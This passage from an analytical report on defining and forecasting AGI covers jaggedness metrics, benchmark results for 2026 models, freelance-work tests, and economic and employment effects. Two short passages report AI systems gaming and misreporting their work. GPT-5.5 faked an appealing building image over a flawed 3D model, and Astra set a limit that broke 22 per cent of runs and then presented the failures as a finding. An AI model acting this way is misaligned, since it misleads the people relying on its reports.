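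Toner would prefer that people name the specific event they expect to change the world, such as the full automation of AI research, AI as adaptable as people, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. A commenter on *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly recommends asking about specific capabilities instead of AGI or transformative AI. Another commenter doubts that anyone can remove the vagueness while the nature of future AI remains unknown. People could still disagree about whether AI research is "fully automated" if a person approves the budget, but they would know what they disagreed about, which is often not true when people argue about AGI.

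## Whether breadth and depth arrive together

Toner's advice to name specific abilities matters most if those abilities arrive at different times. AGI would come well before superintelligence if AI improved evenly, but an AI that improves unevenly may solve mathematical problems that no expert could solve while it still can't manage a small business. By September 2026 there were examples of both. OpenAI had its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, while Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) describes an AI running a shop in San Francisco that fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in four months.

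### Measuring jaggedness

Jaggedness is the unevenness of a system's strengths and weaknesses relative to the human pattern. People are uneven too, so a system whose strengths and weaknesses match theirs counts as smooth. In a 2026 paper, Morris and colleagues propose a way to quantify jaggedness.

They first convert each test result into a z-score, the number of standard deviations between the system's score and the human average:

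z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the system's score, μ is the average human score, and σ is the standard deviation of human scores, a measure of how widely they vary. Some systems are so far above people at one task that a single result would swamp the rest, so the researchers clip every z-score to a range such as −3 to 3. If human scores follow a bell curve, 3 is roughly the 99.9th percentile. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the clipped scores:

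J = √[ ((z₁ − m)² + (z₂ − m)² + … + (z_N − m)²) / N ]

N is the number of tasks and m is the system's average clipped z-score. A J of 0 means the system is equally far above or below people on every task. The worked example uses AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school students, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

| Model | Test | Human average | Standard deviation | Model's score | z-score |
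|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

With two tasks, the index J is half the gap between the z-scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the gap is 3.01, so J is about 1.50. For Gemini 3 Pro it is 1.82, so J is 0.91. Gemini 3 Pro, the newer model, is better at both tasks, and it is also smoother because it improved more at its weaker one.

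Morris and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and two tasks are too few for it to be much more. A different pair of tasks might have shown the model becoming more jagged. The human baselines also differ, since people who take the AIME are far better at mathematics than most. Against ordinary adults, both models would probably reach the upper limit of 3 in mathematics, and their jaggedness indices would be about 2.0 and 1.3. The tests also have different maximum scores, 2.50 standard deviations on the 15-question AIME and 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1, so a model that made no mistakes on either would still have a jaggedness index of 0.47.

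Clipping also makes it harder to tell from the index whether depth is growing faster than breadth. A system whose best abilities rose from 3 standard deviations above people to 30 would have the same index as before. If its weak abilities also improved slightly, its index could fall even though the actual gap between its best and worst abilities had grown. Unlike Fourati's averages, the index measures only spread, so it has to be read alongside the scores themselves.

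An example in the same units helps show how jaggedness affects the order of events. Suppose a system becomes an AGI when it scores at least 0 on all of five tasks, and a superintelligence when it scores at least 3 on all five. Two systems start with the same average score, and each of their abilities improves by one standard deviation a year, without clipping.

| Year | Even system | Uneven system |
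|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1, −1, −1, −1, −1 | 2, 1, −1, −3, −4 |
| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 (AGI) | 3, 2, 0, −2, −3 |
| 4 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 (superintelligence) | 6, 5, 3, 1, 0 (AGI) |
| 7 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 9, 8, 6, 4, 3 (superintelligence) |

The uneven system becomes an AGI three years later than the even one, and by then it is already superhuman on three of the five tasks. But the wait from AGI to superintelligence is three years in both cases, so unevenness alone doesn't shorten it. The wait would be shorter only if the weak abilities improved faster than they do here.

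Breadth and depth might arrive together. Morris and colleagues expect AI abilities to remain uneven, but accept that a sufficiently advanced AGI could teach itself whatever it was bad at. They also suggest that more varied training data may make a model's abilities more even, while training it on problems with automatically checkable answers may make its strongest abilities stand out more.

### A common factor behind the scores

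*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that models with high scores on one benchmark tended to have high scores on others. If each ability improved independently, a model's coding score would not help predict its science score. The paper used the method psychologists use to study the g factor in people. It analyzed published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. More than half the possible scores were missing, but eight benchmarks had enough data to compare in pairs. All 28 pairs were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.82.

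Nineteen models had scores on all five core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and doctoral-level science. A single common factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in their scores. In people, the equivalent figure is usually 40 to 60 per cent.

The 90 per cent is inflated, because newer models tend to be better at everything. Reading ability and running speed would also be strongly correlated in a group of children aged five to fifteen, because older children do better at both. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the common factor's share fell to 77 per cent, which is still high.

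Krakauer also looked at models released close together. The common factor explained 92 per cent of the variation among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 77 per cent among seven from the following six months. Krakauer thinks the factor weakened because laboratories, which had all been training larger models on more data, began to specialise in reasoning, coding and tool use. Seven models per period is a small sample from which to infer a trend. Among four models released after September 2024, the share fell to 64 per cent on a four-benchmark version of the test, and a second factor seemed to appear, separating long chains of reasoning from recall. Four models are too few to confirm the second factor, and it was not statistically significant in any group large enough to test.

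Krakauer also argues that the common factor hides trade-offs, in which improving one ability weakens another. The evidence is that once the common factor is removed, the correlations between benchmarks are mostly negative, averaging −0.24. But with five benchmarks that count about equally, the average would be close to −0.25 even without real trade-offs, because a model that does better than its overall level on some benchmarks must do worse than that level on others. The correlations between individual pairs of benchmarks are more informative than the average. Competition mathematics and doctoral-level science stay positively correlated, as do arithmetic and coding.

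A strong common factor can also coexist with severe jaggedness. Suppose three models score 60, 80 and 100 on one test, where people average 50, and score 5, 10 and 15 on another, where people average 90. The scores are perfectly correlated, yet the best model scores twice the human average on the first test and a sixth of it on the second. Krakauer's result is therefore evidence that abilities tend to rise together, but not that they reach the human level together. It also covers only questions whose answers are easy to mark. None of the five core benchmarks tests whether a model can remember last week's work or satisfy a client.

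### The claims of September 2026

After OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Brockman and Huang claimed that AGI had arrived. At the launch, Brockman predicted that people would eventually date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal announcement, he replied that the term "AGI" no longer affected OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a spiritual concept, Huxiu reports. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI did not claim AGI in its launch materials.

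The AGI Society compared Astra with tests of general intelligence proposed over several decades. These include Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, Nilsson's employment test, and a list of ten varied tasks from Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality. For some tests the only evidence came from earlier GPT models, and for others there was none. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that the society concluded the published evidence did not yet show that Astra was an AGI. The article rightly adds that Astra may have abilities that have not been tested.

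The table compares Astra's results with some higher scores that other models have since achieved. The later figures come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, except those in the last row, which come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

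| Test | What the system has to do | GPT-6 Astra | Later, higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve expert-level mathematics problems | 97.6% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out the rules of unexplained games | 62.7% or 99.9% | – |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6% | – |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete professional assignments with several steps | 59.3% | GPT-6.2 Astra, 5.2 points higher |
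| AutomationBench | Carry out business workflows across several programs | 41.4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 53.9% |
| RoboDojo | Control a simulated two-armed robot | 29.8% | Claude Fable 5.2, 64.9% |
| Remote Labor Index | Complete paid freelance projects to a professional standard | About 21% | Claude Fable 5.2, 41.3% |

These percentages can't be compared directly. Most adults would score close to zero on FrontierMath, so 97.6 per cent there is far above the human average, while the same score on a test of everyday tasks might be ordinary. Calculating a jaggedness index from the table would require the human average and standard deviation for every row.

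Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 reflect how many actions it took compared with a human player, not the percentage of games it won. For each level, the scoring formula divides the number of actions the human needed by the number the AI needed, and squares the result. At the benchmark's launch, the human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. An AI that takes ten times as many actions as the human gets 1 per cent for that level. An AI that took about 26 per cent more actions than the human on every level would score 62.7 per cent.

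Astra got the higher score with the software that preserved its reasoning. The standard software carries forward only the notes Astra selects, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had improved from 7.8 to 38.3 per cent with similar settings. François Chollet considers such settings fair if they are available to every customer and weren't developed for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. But with software built for a particular game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on that game and zero on one the software wasn't designed for.

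By Chollet's standard, Astra's score of 99.9 per cent is a reasonable measure of what it can do in these games. But the games are closed worlds with fixed rules and goals, so ARC Prize does not treat a perfect score as proof of AGI.

### From exams to paid work

The Remote Labor Index tests AIs on whole jobs, using 240 projects from freelancers in 23 fields such as architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The projects were worth about $144,000 in total. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Human evaluators compare each AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

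In October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5 per cent of the projects, or six of the 240. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent, or about 99 projects. Better models explain only part of the increase. In the July tests, a second AI played a demanding client, inspected each piece of work and sent it back for correction. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, three times that of its rivals.

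The Center for AI Safety, which runs the evaluation, tried replacing its human judges with AI. The AI judge gave GPT-5.5 a score almost three times too high. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, but its 3D model of the building was flawed. A judge could catch this only by opening the 3D model in the right software and inspecting it, and AI is bad at that kind of work, both when doing projects and when judging them.

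Epoch AI ran a similar test on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research. Fable 5.1 and Astra met 65 per cent of the standards that Epoch sets for employees, but Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. The systems did better at clearly defined tasks such as coding than at tasks that called for judgement. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that those two models and four others also fell short of the employee standard a month later.

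A system can solve nearly all of a set of expert mathematics problems and still fail four out of five freelance jobs. One reason is that a job usually requires several skills, and a serious failure in any of them can ruin the result. Suppose a project needs five skills, and a system succeeds at four of them 95 per cent of the time and at the fifth 25 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, it completes about 20 per cent of projects. Perfecting the four strong skills would raise that only to 25 per cent, but doubling the success rate of the weak one would raise it to 41 per cent. Tests of whole jobs are therefore much more sensitive to a system's weaknesses than exams in one subject are.

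Reliability matters for the same reason. Huxiu reports that Astra can work alone for about 12 hours on tasks when a 50 per cent success rate is enough, but for only 70 minutes when 80 per cent is required. According to IBTimes UK, in November GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of a set of questions about spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. An employer who needs the right answer every time would care more about that figure than about the model's best attempt.

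### Which definitions has AI met?

By the loosest definition, AGI arrived years ago. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google says it came with the first large language models, which could attempt an open-ended range of tasks they had not been trained for. Those models were general but not very good, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, replies that a truly general system would not need to read the entire internet first.

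The research firm Forrester calls Astra an early form of "competent AGI", according to Diario TI. Forrester bases the label on Astra's learning, collaboration and tool-building, not on the percentile that defines Competent AGI in Google DeepMind's grid. Its analysts accept that Astra's learning lasts only a session and that its collaboration is unreliable.

| Category or definition | Most relevant evidence | Met by December 2026? |
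|---|---|---|
| Narrow superhuman AI | Proofs of theorems that had defeated mathematicians | Yes, in parts of mathematics |
| AGI as an open-ended range of tasks (Agüera y Arcas) | Large language models since their early versions | Yes |
| AGI as learning any human skill as efficiently as people (ARC Prize) | 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | In short games, but not shown for skills in general |
| Competent AGI, at or above the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, and failure to meet Epoch's employee standard | Not shown |
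| AGI as outperforming people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | The same two results | No, judging by these tests |
| AGI as matching a well-educated adult on all ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Learning that does not outlast a session | Probably not |
| AGI as automating most non-physical work at expert level, including projects lasting months (METR) | 12 hours of independent work at 50% reliability | No |
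| Superintelligence | All of the above | No |

The fourth and fifth verdicts depend on how well a few tests represent the economy. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks. Freelance projects are also a small and unusual part of all work. Even so, a system that outperformed people at most valuable work should do more than two-fifths of these projects.

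However, 100 per cent is too high a standard for AI, because a second professional would not match the first every time. Hardly anyone could do professional work in 23 fields, so a system that completes 41.3 per cent of these projects is already very broad compared with any one person. It falls short only when compared with a different specialist for each job, which is the right comparison for OpenAI's charter because an employer can choose whom to hire.

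### Are the weak abilities catching up?

Some AI abilities are clearly improving. According to Hindustan Times, Claude Fable's score on RoboDojo rose from 27.6 per cent with version 5.1 to 64.9 per cent with version 5.2, and the newer model was also better at controlling robots in tasks it hadn't been specifically trained for. In March, six months before Astra's results, no leading model had reached 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt.

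Progress is still uneven. Astra set records in mathematics, but the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that it did worse than its predecessor at customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents, Live Science reports. On Epoch AI's scale, which combines many benchmarks, Astra scores 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 leads with 167, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The six-point gap between Astra's two scores is larger than its four-point overall lead over GPT-5.6 Sol. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar profile for Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first overall on a test of 206 tasks in 11 fields but was poor at software engineering. Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expect the best models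 to matter most and left out government and real estate, so even a high score on every task would not have shown that a system was general.

It is also hard to predict which weakness will last longest. In programming, tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for AI, but 新智元 reports that this pattern did not hold across the Remote Labor Index. Forecasters therefore can't predict the order in which AI will become able to do jobs just from how long those jobs take people.

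AI so far looks more like the uneven system in the earlier table than the even one. It has become superhuman in parts of mathematics before meeting an ordinary employer's standard for research assistance, and any system that eventually satisfies a demanding definition of AGI will probably be superhuman at many things already. How soon superintelligence would follow depends on which abilities are still weak at that point. One of them may be the ability to retain what it learns. Astra invented its own compact notation to keep track of the games in ARC-AGI-3, but according to Huxiu it discards such inventions after each task. A system that could keep what it learned might remove many of its other weaknesses through practice, and superintelligence could then follow soon. If each weakness instead needs its own remedy, as robot control and graphic design may, AI could remain superhuman in some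 fields and unreliable in others for much longer.

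## Whether capability brings transformation

Even if AI overcame its remaining weaknesses, most people's lives might change little for years. An AI that stayed unreliable at most jobs might still transform the world by excelling at a few. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* therefore treats technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society as separate targets.

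### AI as normal technology

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument that transformation will lag far behind capability. They still consider AI important, and in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) calls it a transformative technology on the scale of the industrial revolution. Genewein and colleagues use "normal technology" for a future in which AGI matters no more than the internet or smartphones, a much smaller impact than Narayanan describes. Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI sets no time limit, so a technology that is normal in Narayanan's sense could meet it.

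The dispute is mostly about speed. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe a long causal chain between better AI and its effects on society. Researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, people learn to use the products, and finally organisations, professions and laws adapt. Better models speed up the first stage but do little for the last. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of their thesis.

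Factories took about 40 years to adapt to electricity. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove all the machines through belts and gears. Owners first replaced the engine with an electric power source and changed nothing else, which didn't work. The gains came once they realised that electricity could carry power to any part of the building and they rearranged the factory around the assembly line. This change also required new ways of training and hiring workers, and new labour laws. Narayanan expects AI to require a similar reorganisation, which would take decades and has not really begun even in software.

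Unreliability, as well as habit, can slow adoption. An AI agent that gets 70 per cent of tasks right might succeed at the same 70 per cent every time, so a firm could safely give it those. Or it might fail at each task 30 per cent of the time, which would make it nearly useless without supervision. Narayanan's team at Princeton tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

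Software is a good test of the thesis, because programmers adopted AI quickly and face few regulations. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) divide the job into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering it, which includes testing the program and answering for its faults. They cite a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, in which AI agents led to an eightfold increase in lines of code but only 30 per cent more releases. Narayanan estimates that writing code was perhaps a third of the work before AI. If so, doing that third eight times faster would raise a team's output by about 40 per cent, not far from the study's 30 per cent.

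Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that better AI will never take over the other two-thirds. Once AI can make a decision, they say, every firm can make it equally well, so firms compete on harder decisions that still need people. This assumes that people will always be better than AI at some harder decisions, which a sufficiently demanding definition of AGI rules out. Their other reason is that societies can choose to keep people accountable through law and professional norms. That could work, but it depends on politics and competition as much as on technology.

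Critics also doubt that gradual change must stay gradual. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive slowly at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* questions whether each advance in AI must wait for firms to deploy the previous one widely. A system that became superhuman at coding might acquire general skills that let it improve in other areas with little real-world feedback.

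Narayanan has since allowed for an exception. The 2025 guide held that the thesis would survive even AI that improved itself, but in the 2026 talk he says the framework is correct unless there is some discontinuity, and gives recursive self-improvement as the example. He still doubts that self-improvement would put everyone out of work. A new medicine, for instance, often needs 10 to 15 years of clinical trials with thousands of people, and a laboratory can't shorten them by improving its software.

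### Weak links

Economists argue that capable AI might not transform the economy even if everyone adopted it at once. If production needs many different tasks, the slowest ones limit total output. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Jones (2026) calls these tasks weak links. Jones notes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

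A toy economy shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that output is the harmonic mean of productivity across n equally important tasks:

Output = n ÷ (1/a₁ + 1/a₂ + … + 1/aₙ)

Here a₁ is productivity on the first task, and so on. Productivity on every task starts at 1, so output does too. If AI makes productivity on a task unlimited, that task's fraction falls to zero. With ten tasks, unlimited productivity on five of them leaves a sum of 5, and output is 10 ÷ 5 = 2. Unlimited productivity on nine tasks raises output to 10.

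These figures assume that the workers on the automated tasks stop working. If they move to the remaining tasks instead, the gains are much larger. When AI takes over nine tasks out of ten, ten times as many people can work on the last one. That task's output rises to 10, its fraction falls to 1/10, and total output is 10 ÷ (1/10) = 100.

| Share of tasks AI takes over | Tenfold productivity, workers stay put | Unlimited productivity, freed workers idle | Unlimited productivity, freed workers move |
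|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 | 10,000 |

Automating the last few tasks raises output the most. If productivity in automated tasks is unlimited and displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, automating the first half of the economy only doubles output, while going from 90 to 99 per cent automation multiplies it by ten.

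*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) derives the same hundredfold gain from a more general model and lists several reasons to distrust it. The need for chips and electricity would limit AI's productivity. The paper estimates that the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most about 100 million simulated workers. Nobody knows what share of tasks will resist automation either. The toy model also leaves out land, buildings and energy, and assumes that workers can change occupations instantly, for example from accountant to nurse.

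The harmonic mean also fixes how easily one task can make up for another, at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. A higher elasticity means that firms can shift more readily between inputs. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for capital and labour in the United States. The toy model's value is near the low end of that range, and most other values in the range would give larger gains.

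Its most serious omission is a time period. A hundredfold rise in output would mean explosive growth of about 58 per cent a year if it took ten years, but less than 5 per cent a year if it took a century.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates how automation has contributed to American growth since 1950, then simulates how quickly growth would rise as machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. In the simulation, growth accelerates for at least 75 years and eventually reaches 5 per cent a year or more. But output is only 4 per cent higher by 2040, and 19 per cent higher by 2060, than it would have been without the acceleration. Two versions of the simulation look very similar for the first 75 years but end differently. In one, AI eventually automates everything and income becomes infinite in a finite time. In the other, people keep a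 few tasks for ever and growth falls back to the slow rate at which people improve.

Jones and Tonetti warn that these numbers are very preliminary. They asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks machines had automated at different dates, and they call those estimates the weak link in their results. The simulation also extends the historical pattern of automation, in which engineers built a different machine for each kind of work. A single AI that could learn most remaining jobs would break that pattern.

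According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, and he does not regard slow growth as a sign that it is unimportant.

### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as world output rising at least 30 per cent above its previous peak in a single year. Their main argument is that AI would turn labour into something investment can produce. A country can build more factories when it gets richer, but it can't quickly produce more adults. If AI can do people's work, the country can build more AI workers too, and some of those can do research that makes the rest more productive.

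Erdil and Besiroglu model an economy with AI workers as Y = A × Kᵝ, where Y is output, A is the level of technology, and K is capital, including the AI workers. The exponent β measures how much output rises when capital grows. Growth keeps accelerating if β plus the return to research effort exceeds 1. They put the return to research at about 0.32, which already accounts for new ideas becoming harder to find. β therefore only has to exceed about 0.68, which means that doubling the number of machines and AI workers would have to raise output by more than about 60 per cent.

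Growth could be explosive even without new technology if AI workers were cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed that an AI worker needs as much computation as a human brain. Using a central estimate of the brain's computation, they put the cost at about $15,000 per worker. At that price, an economy that invested a fifth of its output could grow by more than 30 per cent a year. If the brain does ten times as much computation, the cost rises to $150,000, and the economy would have to invest everything it produced to grow that fast. Computing was getting cheaper fast enough to offset this tenfold increase in about eight years, but the calculation leaves out the cost of robots.

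Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that regulation would prevent widespread automation followed by explosive growth. Between the 1780s and the 1840s, England banned the export of industrial machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but the bans failed because smugglers got both out of the country. Even so, Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of such automation and growth this century at only about even.

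Transformation depends on AI taking over the weak links as well, and two kinds of work might be hard to automate. The first is physical work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if even one essential physical task were impossible to automate at any finite cost, people would keep some work however much computing power existed. Impossibility is a strong assumption, because AI is quickly getting better at controlling robots, at least in simulation. If automating the task is expensive but possible, the result holds only while computing power remains limited.

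The other is research, where *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI laboratories. If the tasks that only people can do shrink too slowly, they take up a growing share of the cost of research and eventually determine its pace. The paper adds that more capable AI researchers can't sustain an acceleration unless they also become cheaper to run, so that a laboratory can afford more of them. In this model, efficiency gains increase the number of researchers, as population growth does in a human economy.

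Both camps agree on much of the arithmetic, and Jones and Tonetti's own model produces explosive growth if automation is complete. They disagree about how soon AI will automate the last tasks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on a personal blog, expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario. The post attributes much of the gap to different beliefs about how broad AI's abilities will be.

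The breadth of a system's abilities matters economically, though the debate about definitions tends to obscure this. If a system could do 90 per cent of tasks superbly, the other 10 per cent might still limit economic growth, while a less brilliant system that could do all of them would remove that bottleneck. But an AGI limited to cognitive tasks would still leave most physical work to people, so it would not be enough for the explosive-growth argument.

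### How far a few domains could go

Karnofsky thought AI might transform the world through a few domains, without being general. By 2026 it was extremely strong in two of them, mathematics and software. Besides the Navier–Stokes proof, Genewein and colleagues mention a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. AI also translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted fixes.

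The toy economy suggests that such feats would not be transformative by themselves. If a field accounts for 2 per cent of all tasks, unlimited productivity in it raises output by 2 per cent, or 4 per cent if its workers move to other fields.

But this counts only the tasks that AI does itself. Electric motors only turn, yet they changed work in almost every industry. An AI that could only design machines might have a similar effect. If its designs eventually let machines take over 90 per cent of tasks, the economy would gain as much as if AI had learned to do those tasks directly. This fits historical evidence in a later draft by Jones and Tonetti, which finds that American businesses would have missed 87 per cent of their productivity growth up to 2023 if machines had kept improving at the tasks they did in 1950 but had taken on no new ones. A narrow AI could therefore be transformative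 if its discoveries brought machines into many new kinds of work.

The results in mathematics have not yet been transformative. A proof that certain fluid equations can break down doesn't make aircraft more efficient, and engineers may need years to find a use for it, if there is one. Software has wider effects because almost every industry runs on it, but the GitHub study suggests that much of the extra code never reaches users.

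Genewein and colleagues describe a more plausible route, which they call cognitive industrialization. They expect today's AI abilities to become a cheap commodity with interchangeable suppliers, as many physical goods did through mass production, even if the best models stop improving. One study they cite found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, and another found a thirteenfold fall. Declines like these could let almost anyone afford work that only a leading laboratory can pay for now. They accept that tasks AI still couldn't do would become bottlenecks. Without further progress on those tasks, the result might be closer to the spread of electricity than to the whole industrial revolution.

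A narrow system that is strong in software could also speed up AI research and so produce the broader abilities it lacks. That may be the most powerful effect of the 2026 results, but it would not be transformation without AGI, because the narrow system would have helped to build a general one, which would then cause most of the transformation.

An AI may need a narrower range of abilities to cause harm than to drive economic growth. Jones points out that if a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, breaking one link can do a lot of damage. An AI that was superhuman only at software could help an attacker disable the financial system, even if it could contribute little to running it.

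### Evidence from jobs

Payroll records show some of what AI has done to employment so far. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly data from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers at American firms. It sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could affect, and follows employment from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to June 2026.

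They found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent overall, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent between 2022 and 2026 in the two most exposed groups, while it rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19 per cent lower in 2026 than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the other three.

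Firms had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to take over tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they use it to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace what people learn from textbooks more easily than what they learn from experience, which would explain why older workers avoided the declines.

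They present these findings as descriptive, not as proof that AI was the cause. Young people's employment fell by 18 percentage points more in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. The gap halved to 9 points once they adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation. When they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points, which could be due to chance. Education may be the real cause, or AI may be reducing employment in occupations with many graduates because it is good at the kind of knowledge universities teach. Some differences between the groups also predate ChatGPT. The sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys.

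Iscenko and Millet (2026) consider the AI explanation flawed. They were responding to an earlier version of the study, which reported a decline of 16 per cent. The gap has kept widening since then, long after interest rates peaked, which makes a temporary shock less likely. According to a policy brief from SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain. AI is probably part of the cause, but these studies do not show how large a part.

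There is less evidence that AI has led to mass layoffs. New York State asks firms that report large layoffs to say whether AI was a reason. Narayanan and Kapoor report that by late May 2026 only Nespresso had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. But firms may have reasons not to say yes, and the notices don't cover people who were never hired. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey of over 1,000 executives, in which 21 per cent had made large cuts in anticipation of AI but only 2 per cent had made them because of AI they were already using. Federal Reserve economists estimate that AI has slowed employment growth among software engineers by about 3 percentage points a year. Their method doesn't count the self-employed, so some of the missing engineers may have started their own businesses.

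None of this is close to the scale in Karnofsky's definition. The exposed occupations held about 57 per cent of the jobs of 22- to 25-year-olds, who make up less than a tenth of the workers in the ADP sample. Even if AI caused the entire gap, it would amount to roughly 1 per cent of employment at these firms. Karnofsky's condition about most of the world's work concerns what AI could do, so payrolls can't show that AI has failed to meet it. The Remote Labor Index gives more direct evidence that AI hasn't met the condition, since the best system completes about two-fifths of its freelance projects.

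Both camps expect small effects at this stage, so seeing them today doesn't show which camp is right about the future. In the toy economy, unlimited productivity on the first tenth of tasks raises output by only 11 per cent, or 23 per cent if the freed workers move to the remaining tasks. Better indicators would be how fast the set of tasks that only people can do is shrinking, especially in research and physical work, and whether firms are starting to rebuild their operations around AI, as factory owners eventually did around electricity.

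## How the choice of term changes forecasts

In the autumn of 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in one of six leading AI venues in the previous year (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The group used two different wordings to ask when machines would be able to do everything people do for a living, and the answers were 69 years apart.

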